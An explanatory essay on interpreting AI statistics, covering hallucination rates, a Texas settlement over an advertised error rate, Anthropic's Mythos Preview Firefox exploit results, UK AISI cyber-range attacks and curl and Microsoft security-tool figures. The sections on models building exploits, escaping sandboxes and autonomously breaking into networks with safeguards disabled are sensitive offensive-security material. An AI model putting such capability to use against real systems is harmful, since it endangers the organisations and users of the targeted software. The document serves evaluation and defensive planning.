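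The definition of a hallucination rate matters even more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a rate of 49% for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and 52% after an update in October 2025. The same family of models had major errors in 4.8% or 11.6% of its answers to typical prompts.

Another benchmark, AA-Omniscience, calculates a hallucination rate by dividing the wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The newsletter writer Zieminski reports a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 and, for work that depends on citations, prefers a rival model with a rate of 36%. A model that gets 57 of 100 questions right, gets 37 wrong and declines six has a rate of 86%, although it gave false answers to 37% of the questions. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know. That matters to someone who would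 rather have no answer than a wrong one, but the rate cannot be compared with OpenAI's percentages.

Models guess partly because of how developers score them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that tests which count only correct answers reward lucky guesses, and that developers should change the main tests instead of adding a few new ones that give credit for admitting uncertainty.

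An answer with fewer false statements is not always a better answer. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, scores replies against criteria written for each case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) shows that the model's score fell from 55.4% to 54.1%. The same release cut high-stakes hallucinations by up to 26.8%. The model became better at asking for missing information in general but worse at asking for it before referring someone to a doctor. GPT-5.5 Instant, with its 52.5% reduction in hallucinations, gained 1.8 points after OpenAI adjusted the scores for length. The Oxford study of chatbot users found that much of the accuracy was lost because users did not mention the relevant symptoms, and a reduction in false claims would not reflect that.

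### When a company uses the model more

If a company halves its error rate and triples its use, the number of errors rises by half, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. With GPT-5.2's rates, the company gets more bad answers than before once use grows by more than 44%, since 8.8 ÷ 6.1 is 1.44. Better models attract more use, so the number of errors is likely to rise. The change can still be worthwhile, because the company also gets many more correct answers. But the people who handle complaints will have more work, even if the announcement led them to expect less.

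People may also check a better model less carefully. Suppose a team produces 1,000 answers a month with the old model. If 88 contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of those, about 18 incorrect answers reach customers. With the new model, only 61 answers contain an error, but if reviewers become less careful and catch 60%, about 24 reach customers.

A relative reduction is the right figure when use, prompts and checking all stay the same. Suppose a publisher summarises 500 reports a month with GPT-5.1 Thinking and finds 40 faulty summaries. If it changes only the model, and the 30% reduction holds for its reports, it can expect about 28 faulty summaries (40 × 0.7). The ratio is more useful here than OpenAI's absolute rates, which come from other people's questions.

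### The Texas settlement over one error in 100,000

An absolute rate can be just as hard to use if the seller does not explain what it counts. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that summarises patient records and drafts notes for hospital doctors and nurses. The law firm Goodwin's *Texas AG Enters Into Settlement With Provider of Gen AI Tools* (2024) reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

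Pieces had devised the metrics itself, as the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) explains. As quoted in these accounts, the figure has no unit. It also depends on how the company defined a severe error, because it leaves out all other errors.

The missing unit makes a large difference at the scale of a hospital system. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for its clients. For 5.4 million summaries, one severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean 54 errors, while one per 100,000 statements would mean 1,080 if each summary contained 20 statements.

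A rate that low is also hard to prove. If reviewers check a random sample of n summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support "less than 1 in 100,000", they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. A company could use another AI system to check the summaries, but then the result would depend on how many severe errors that system misses.

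In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced a settlement with Pieces. His office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It told Healthcare Dive that it had signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the state, not a financial settlement. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, the company says the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement did not establish whether the error rate was accurate.

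Pieces agreed to clearly define the metrics behind its figures in all future advertising, according to *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how far they should rely on the software.

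These terms address the weakness in the advertised number better than a fine would have, because a hospital that knows the unit and the definition of "severe" can have its own doctors check a sample of notes and count errors the same way. The hospital couldn't confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000 from a few hundred notes, but two severe errors among 500 would be strong evidence against that rate.

Pieces told HIPAA Journal, a health privacy publication, that the agreement lasts five years and that the state could rescind it after one year if asked. No further enforcement action over the error rate has come to light, and the dispute did not lead to a public count of the errors in the notes.

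## Anthropic's count of 181 Firefox exploits against two

Unlike Pieces Technologies, which advertised an error rate without explaining what it counted, Anthropic published enough detail for anyone to work out what its best-known security figure counts. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it was so skilled at attacking software. Anthropic offered the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, who use it to find flaws in their own code.

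Anthropic's security researchers compared Claude Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning known flaws in the Firefox web browser into *exploits*, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it should not. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, a multiplier of about 90.

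The count is correct and the improvement was large. But 181 is the number of successful runs, and nearly all of them used the same two flaws.

### The test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a test built from old Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 had helped Mozilla find them in version 147 of the browser, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the model did not have to discover anything. Each run started from one group, with five runs per group and 250 in all. The model had to work out which crashes were useful and develop one into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere on the computer. A run scored 1 for full success, 0.5 for partial control of the program and 0 for no progress.

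The test left out the browser's *sandbox*, a barrier that confines a web page's code so that a flaw in one part of the browser does not expose the whole computer. It ran only Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that executes code from web pages, inside a harness that imitated some of the browser's other parts. None of the 181 exploits could therefore have taken over an ordinary user's computer without further work. Carlini and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. Anthropic had stated the limitation more prominently in its earlier account of Opus 4.6's two successful exploits. It called those exploits "crude", and Firefox's other defences would have stopped them.

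Both models worked without the sandbox, so its absence limits what the exploits could do more than it distorts the ratio. A sandbox can also fail, and Carlini and colleagues report that in separate work Mythos Preview combined four web browser flaws into an attack that got past the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system.

### Two flaws behind nearly all the successes

Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, even when it began from a different group of crashes. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without the crashes those flaws caused. It published the results as charts, and the percentages below come from *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises this part of the system card. The run counts assume 250 runs in each version of the test.

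| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes, full success | 0.8% (2 runs) | 72.4% (181) | 90 |
| All crashes, full or partial success | 15.2% (38) | 84.0% (210) | 5.5 |
| Without the two flaws, full success | about 0% | 4.4% (11) | none |
| Without the two flaws, full or partial success | 7.6% (19) | 85.2% (213) | 11 |

Removing two flaws cut Mythos Preview's full successes by 94%, from 181 to 11. Opus 4.6 had almost none left, so the ratio between the two models is no longer meaningful. If partial control also counts, Mythos Preview did as well as before and Opus 4.6 did half as well as before, which doubled the ratio.

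The multiplier also depends on which older model is the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another older Anthropic model, had no full successes in the original test but succeeded in about two runs of 250 in the second version, which removed the two flaws. Mythos Preview's multiplier over Sonnet 4.6 in that version is 5.5. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had spent its original runs on the two flaws, which it identified as promising but could not exploit.

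Because so many runs ended at the same place, 250 runs contain much less information than they seem to. If they were independent, the margin of error on 72.4% would be about 5.5 points either way. That is a fair margin for how often Mythos Preview would succeed if Anthropic repeated the same test. It is far too narrow for how often the model would succeed with other flaws, since taking two away lowered the rate to 4.4%. Survey statisticians, who face the same problem when they interview many people from one village, work out an effective number of observations:

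effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number in each cluster, and r measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 250 runs split evenly between the two flaws, so that m is 125. The 250 runs are then equivalent to about 19 independent runs if r is only 0.1, and to about four if r is 0.5.

Anthropic also counts distinct flaws, which avoids this problem. Mythos Preview achieved full success with four, and Opus 4.6 with one, which it exploited unreliably. The multiplier is four, though it comes from very small numbers. It is more useful to Mozilla's engineers than 90, the ratio of successful runs, because their job is to fix the flaws.

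### Other tests, other ratios

Anthropic tested the same two models in several other ways:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Multiplier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% | 1.24 | 16 points |
| Lower-severity crashes in open-source code | about 250 to 275 | 595 | about 2.3 | about 330 more |
| Full success in Firefox | 0.8% | 72.4% | 90 | 71.6 points |
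| Full takeovers of open-source programs | 0 | 10 | none | 10 more |

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from general descriptions of them. With a baseline of 67%, the multiplier could not have exceeded 1.5 even if Mythos Preview had scored 100%. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a later score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would lower the multiplier to 1.12. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models are close to the highest score the benchmark allows.

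The second and fourth rows come from the same test on about a thousand open-source projects. Each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters those programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. The 595 crashes were at the two lowest levels. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten separate, fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 never got beyond level 3.

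Ten against none can't be expressed as a ratio, but it is still strong evidence. If the models were equally good, each takeover would have been equally likely to come from either, and all ten would have come from Mythos Preview about once in 1,000 tries. The ten takeovers were also on ten different programs, so they are better evidence of what the model can do elsewhere than 181 successes concentrated on two flaws.

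The same thing happens with newer models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on its easy challenges (a multiplier of 4.5), from 15% to 30% on medium ones (2), and from 17% to 39% on hard ones (2.3). Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. A headline could accurately report a 4.5-fold improvement, a twofold improvement, or no progress on the hardest problems.

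### Mozilla's 271 flaws

Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview is a field result, because its engineers used the model on their own product and had to fix what it found. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* reports that Anthropic's researchers found 22 flaws in Firefox with Opus 4.6 during two weeks in February 2026, 14 of them high-severity. In April, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had found, 12.3 times as many as in February.

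The severity split hardly changed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 high-severity flaws, 80 moderate and 11 low, so 66% were high, compared with 64% in February. The extra flaws were therefore not mostly trivial. But a high rating does not mean a working exploit exists. Mozilla rates a flaw high if it produces certain dangerous kinds of crash during normal browsing, and it usually doesn't build an exploit to check. An attacker would generally have to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of defence.

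More than the model changed between February and April. Mozilla built its own harness, which lets the model write and run test cases and discard suspected flaws it cannot reproduce. Mozilla ran many copies at once, each searching a particular file, and connected them to the systems its engineers use to remove duplicates and ship fixes. It credits both better models and better techniques, and says its harness found an impressive number of unknown flaws even with Opus 4.6.

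Nobody has published a comparison in which both models used the final harness for the same time on the same code, so the model's share of the 12.3 is unknown. As a rough illustration, if Mythos Preview finds 2.3 times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 for equal effort, as it did with lower-severity crashes, the harness, larger scale and longer search would account for a factor of a little over five. The model's share could be larger, because Opus 4.6 had searched first and Mozilla had already removed the flaws it found.

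The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports 423 security fixes in April, 5.6 times the previous record of 76 in March. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview. That brings the model's total to roughly 308, or 73%. Other AI models in the same harness found about 37, but Mozilla does not report how long it ran each model, so comparing 308 with 37 is no fairer than comparing 271 with 22.

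More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. For another software company, that may be the most important number in Mozilla's account.

### The dispute over hype

Critics soon accused Anthropic of exaggerating, objecting that the Firefox exploits ran without a sandbox and that the company had based its claim of thousands of severe flaws in other software on far fewer checked reports. Carlini and colleagues had hired security professionals to review 198 reports. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first, so the 198 may not represent the thousands still awaiting review.

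Other sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many security benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that the models appeared tied because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI then combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, into one index. By June 2026 it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Months ahead of trend are more useful than a multiplier to a security team, which has to decide how soon to be ready.

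ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks behind this result, addresses the complaint about missing protections. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and leaves the engine's standard protections on. Anthropic ran its own models on it and gave all results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. Epoch AI lists ExploitBench among the tests where Mythos Preview made its biggest gains.

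The evidence on finding flaws is weaker than the evidence on exploiting them. Across 21 large organisations, the number of severe flaws on public record was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Over the same period Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the rise probably came from more searching. Earlier models could have found some of these flaws, and in curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is probably in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better.

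Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* quotes Bobby Holley of Mozilla as saying that Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. A sceptic can take this as proof that the model does nothing new. Holley found it encouraging because it suggests that defenders could eventually find all the flaws. Elite human ability is also a high standard. Researchers that good are scarce, and Mozilla could run many copies of the model at once.

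The critics correctly described what the figure of 181 measured, which Anthropic had disclosed, but any who concluded that the model's abilities were ordinary were wrong.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures something closer to a real attack. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has a model try to break into them without human help. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that takes a human professional about 20 hours. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that it completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. That is about 1.4 times as many steps, but there is no ratio for completed attacks because no earlier model had completed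 one.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The model also solved an industrial network that no earlier model had solved. Both ranges were easier targets than a well-defended company, and The Last Ones contained a weak route that AISI had left for models to find.

AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a harder range that had no deliberate weak route, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had solved the range in every run they completed (12 and 11 runs respectively), while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

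Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 78% to 100%. All twelve were also on a single network, so, like the Firefox runs, they show how reliably the model beats one target but give much less evidence of how many others it could beat.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, collects the conditions that AISI attached to the result. Several made the attack easier than it would be against a careful company:

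- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders.
- A router error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates.

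The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so an attacker had less to navigate but also fewer weak points to find. Working alone with a limited budget probably held the models back, and AISI did not measure how much they could do with a skilled attacker directing them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI describing its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

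The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article reports further down that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Some news reports added their own multiplier by comparing the five hours with the five months that AISI had spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that this compares taking a test with building it. The AISI figures do support a comparison of the two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast, at about 40% of the cost.

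Figures for the fastest or cheapest run mislead in other cases too. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost under $50. The full search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the cost per finding was a few hundred dollars.

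### Why a smaller multiplier does not mean a smaller threat

The risk to a company depends on what attackers can do now, while a multiplier compares two models. Even if a reader replaces the multiplier of 90 with 5.5 or 1.24, Mythos Preview still built 181 working exploits from flaws that had been public for weeks at most. A lower ratio changes the estimate of how fast the technology improved between two releases, but it doesn't make any network safer.

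Low success rates can also be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. Suppose an attack succeeds 4.4% of the time, the rate in the harder version of the Firefox test. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 1 − (1 − 0.044)⁵⁰, or 89%. Attempts against a single target are unlikely to be independent, since every attempt will fail if the program has no usable flaw. An attacker who targets 50 companies has a better chance, because some of them are likely to have the flaw.

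Other models also catch up. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by about four months on narrow security tasks and seven months on simulated networks. By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore gave defenders a few months to prepare.

Evidence of real attacks appeared later than the test results. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. A sceptic could reasonably have cited this. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The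 agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were exploiting known ones faster and more cheaply, often with inexpensive open models.

### Decisions for a security team

The Firefox figure of 181 matters most to organisations that are slow to install updates. Every flaw in the test already had a fix, so a company that had moved to Firefox 148 was safe from all 181 exploits. Carlini and colleagues warn that turning a published flaw into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks and now takes much less time. A team that allows 30 days for browser updates should shorten the limit to a few days at most. The NCSC went further after the Zero Energy result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises its advice as patching within hours and exposing fewer systems to the internet.

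The drop from 181 to 11 shows software developers how much they can gain by fixing the few most exploitable flaws first, though partial successes did not fall. A team with hundreds of unfixed flaws could have a model rank them, a skill in which Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview has a real advantage.

A team without access to the strongest model has little reason to wait for it. The ratios for finding and reproducing flaws are modest, at 1.24 and 2.3, and Carlini and colleagues found severe flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, which was generally available. Mozilla built its harness with public models and later swapped in Mythos Preview. A team that builds its harness the same way can run the old and new models on the same files with the same budget and count the confirmed flaws. The resulting multiplier would apply to its own code and show whether the new model is worth its price.

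Mozilla's count of 271 is mainly useful for planning staffing. If a company's engineers can fix 20 security flaws a month and its first scan finds 200, they will need ten months to fix them all, and a model that finds twice as many would only lengthen the list. The company should add people to do repairs before it pays for more searching.

The right number for Zero Energy depends on the decision. The median of $168 suits an estimate of what an attack costs, but someone deciding how fast staff must respond to an alarm should use the fastest run, because a defence that is only fast enough for the median attacker will be too late for about half of them. A company whose security staff go home at six on Friday evening and return at eight on Monday morning leaves its network unwatched for 62 hours, long enough for the median run of either Astra model. AISI tested both models on a network that nobody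 was watching.

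## Security alarms when real threats are rare

Mozilla had to repair hundreds of real flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox. Other developers first have to work out which of a scanner's findings are security flaws. The most detailed public record of this work comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly writes about the security reports the project receives and their outcomes.

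### Two scans of curl

On 6 May 2026 Stenberg received the results of a Mythos Preview scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code. They listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. He and his colleagues reviewed them for several hours and accepted one, at the lowest severity level. Of the other four, three described limitations that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug.

In the autumn curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic checks important open-source projects for flaws. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the first results arrived on 5 November and listed 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of them low-severity and one medium. The project's verdicts on both scans were:

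| Verdict | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Share that were vulnerabilities | 20% | 11% |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards. Its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

A slightly smaller share of OSS Scanner's reports to curl were real vulnerabilities than of the other reports curl received. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities at 15% to 16% in the spring. About 43% of the reports earlier in the year described an ordinary bug, so nearly 60% identified a real problem of some kind. For OSS Scanner, that share was 41 of 45, or 91%. Stenberg concludes that its reports are of high quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

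The gap between 11% and 15% is also too small to mean much. At the spring rate, 45 reports would have contained seven vulnerabilities instead of five, and chance could easily produce that difference. Curl had become stricter by November, and now treats far-fetched problems as plain bugs. If just two of the 36 bugs would have counted as vulnerabilities under the old standard, the scanner's rate would have been 15.6%.

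### Why later scans have lower precision

Stenberg credits three other AI tools with between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before Anthropic's Mythos Preview scan. Fixing flaws lowers the base rate for the next scanner, so its precision falls even if it is just as good as the earlier ones.

Suppose a program has 100,000 places where a flaw could be, and 250 of them contain one. Three companies scan it in turn, and the developers fix the real flaws each scan finds before the next one starts. Each scanner finds 80% of the remaining flaws and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless places.

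| Scan | Flaws present | Flaws found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 250 | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| Second | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Third | 10 | 8 | 10 | 44% |

In practice the third scanner would probably do worse than this, because the flaws that the first two missed tend to be harder to find. A vendor can therefore report far better precision by scanning a neglected program than by scanning curl with the same tool.

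This also weakens Stenberg's conclusion in May that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Part of his evidence was that earlier tools had led to more fixes, though he acknowledged that they had easier bugs to find. A fair test would run the newer model on the version of curl that the first tool scanned. The Mythos scan was also a single run that someone else did for him, so it is weak evidence of what repeated searching would have found.

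Despite the low precision, curl still had flaws to find. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 at once, and that he had brought it forward because one of them was "rather significant". Outside researchers, nearly all of them using AI, kept finding problems that the organised scans had missed. In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and found 22 issues, one of which curl had confirmed as a vulnerability when Stenberg wrote Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

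Whether such scans are worthwhile depends on how much checking a project can do. If each of the 45 reports took two hours to check, the team spent 90 hours, or 18 hours per vulnerability but only about two per real problem. That is still a burden on a small team. Stenberg (2026) counted more than one security report a day in the spring in *The pressure*, four to five times the 2024 rate. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post less serious reports in public, partly so that more volunteers can help assess them.

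Stenberg argues that curl cannot ignore the reports, because some describe real flaws that attackers could find too. But he writes that AI often finds bugs no user has ever run into, and that curl may reconsider its part in OSS Scanner if the findings stay this trivial.

### Microsoft's 6.5 times as many malicious emails

Companies ask their staff to report emails that look like phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files). A security analyst has to check each report, and most of the emails are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI system, the Phishing Triage Agent, that reads the reported emails first. It closes the reports it judges harmless and passes the rest to an analyst.

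Pinkston (2025) announced in *Microsoft Ignite 2025* that the agent had "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", without saying what it was compared with or giving a footnote. On the same day, Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) said analysts detect malicious emails "up to 550% faster", with a footnote that leads to the study. By March 2026, the 6.5 figure had become a comparison with people. The Microsoft blogger cristinadagamah (2026) wrote in *Security Copilot in Defender* that the agent finds 6.5 times more malicious alerts "than human analysts working alone".

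*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time as analysts without it. Pinkston and cristinadagamah left out "per minute of their time", and without those words the claim is impossible. Analysts without the agent found 79% of the malicious emails, so finding every one would be only 1.27 times as many. Analysts with the agent found 88%, or nine more per 100.

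Most of the 6.5-fold gain comes from analysts reading fewer emails. Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each of them 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Only 11 of the 93 were malicious. One group worked without AI, one saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and one received emails in the agent's order without knowing it. All three groups read every email. Bono then calculated how the analysts would have done if they had read only what the agent flagged, as they would with the product. Skipping the other emails accounts for 83% of the gain, and seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons accounts for the other 17%.

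The size of the multiplier depends on how many emails the analysts can safely skip. Bono calculated it for four cases:

| Share of reported emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and sensitivity | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The headline uses the top row, in which the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious, and an agent that misses one in five malicious emails would still catch all 11 about once in 12 tries. Bono writes that an 80% catch rate is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples, so the second row is a better guide for a company whose mail resembles Microsoft's.

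Suppose such a company receives 1,000 reported emails a month, of which 120 are malicious. Without the agent, its analysts read all 1,000 and find 95 of the 120, which takes 33 hours at two minutes per email. With the agent at 80%, they read only the 120 emails it flags, 96 of which are malicious, and recognise 84 of those. The trial's analysts spent longer on malicious emails when they had the agent, so we allow three minutes per email, or six hours in total. With the agent, the company's analysts find about five times as many malicious emails per hour, but 11 fewer over the month.

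The loss of 11 is uncertain, because the difference in detection between the groups was not statistically significant in this scenario. The company would also get fewer false alarms. With an agent of this quality, 88% of the emails analysts called malicious really were, compared with 42% when they worked alone. Saving 27 hours a month may easily be worth the loss, especially if the analysts spend a few of those hours checking a sample of the emails the agent closed. They should do this without seeing its verdicts, because when Bono planted malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared, analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of them, while those without the agent missed 17%.

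To do this calculation, a security team needs the share of its own reported emails that are malicious, the agent's precision and sensitivity on those reported emails, and the time its analysts take now. Microsoft's announcements include none of these. Microsoft (2026) does give one absolute figure, more than 200 hours a month saved by a customer, a Pennsylvania hospital network. In the same post, Microsoft calls the research "independent", although a Microsoft employee ran the trial, and says analysts worked up to 78% faster, a figure that is not in Bono's paper. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft unveils AI agents to automate security operations* merged rate and speed into "6.5 times faster per minute", which has no clear meaning.

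### How low the false-positive rate has to be

Reported emails are a fairly easy case, since employees have already picked out the suspicious ones and about one in eight is malicious. A detector that watches everything on a network faces much rarer targets. The precision formula gives the false-positive rate it needs. Half of the alarms are right when there are as many correct alarms as false ones, that is, when

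b × s = (1 − b) × f

where b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Solving for f gives the highest rate a buyer can accept:

f = (b × s) / (1 − b)

When the target is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate, or lower. With a sensitivity of 80%:

| Base rate | Real threats per 1,000,000 cases | Threats caught | Highest false-positive rate for 50% precision |
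|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (reported emails) | 120,000 | 96,000 | 10.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 0.08% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 16 | 0.0016% |

A buyer who wants nine in ten alarms to be right has to divide the false-positive rates in the last column by nine. Even a detector that caught every threat could have a false-positive rate only a quarter higher than the limits in the table.

The bottom row comes from Axelsson's 2000 analysis of intrusion detection, which means spotting break-ins from computers' activity records. He assumed a small office with a few dozen users, whose machines produce a million records a day. Two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would make 20 of those records suspicious. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be right. If it caught 70% of the suspicious records, which is more realistic,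 58% of its alarms would be right. He concluded that the number of false alarms limits what such a system can do far more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

Axelsson chose the threshold of one half himself and thought it generous. Nobody had yet tested how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he turned to research on operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Burglars had long exploited this weakness, because guards used to false alarms respond less carefully to a real one.

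Axelsson's figures are assumptions about a small 1990s office, and counting by record makes break-ins look rarer than counting by incident would. But the test he proposed is still hard for current AI. *HIDBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models that look for break-ins in computer records, reports an average precision of 89% and a false-positive rate of 0.008% on one of its easier datasets. At Axelsson's base rate, a detector with that false-positive rate could have a precision of at most 20%. High scores were also harder to maintain on the benchmark's more complex datasets.

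Security companies can get round the problem by running the detector only on cases where real threats are more common. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes another Microsoft agent, which investigates incidents that other tools have already flagged and ranked as important. It looks for parts of the attack that those tools missed, and raised a new alarm in about 15% of incidents. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of its alarms and judged 871 correct, a precision of 80.1%.

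That number is more useful to a security team than the 6.5-times figure, because it was measured in the field and shows directly how much of the analysts' time the alarms will waste. It comes from 208 organisations out of tens of thousands that have the agent, and customers who bother to grade alarms may not be typical. But the ten largest contributors supplied only 23% of the grades, so the result does not depend on a handful of customers.

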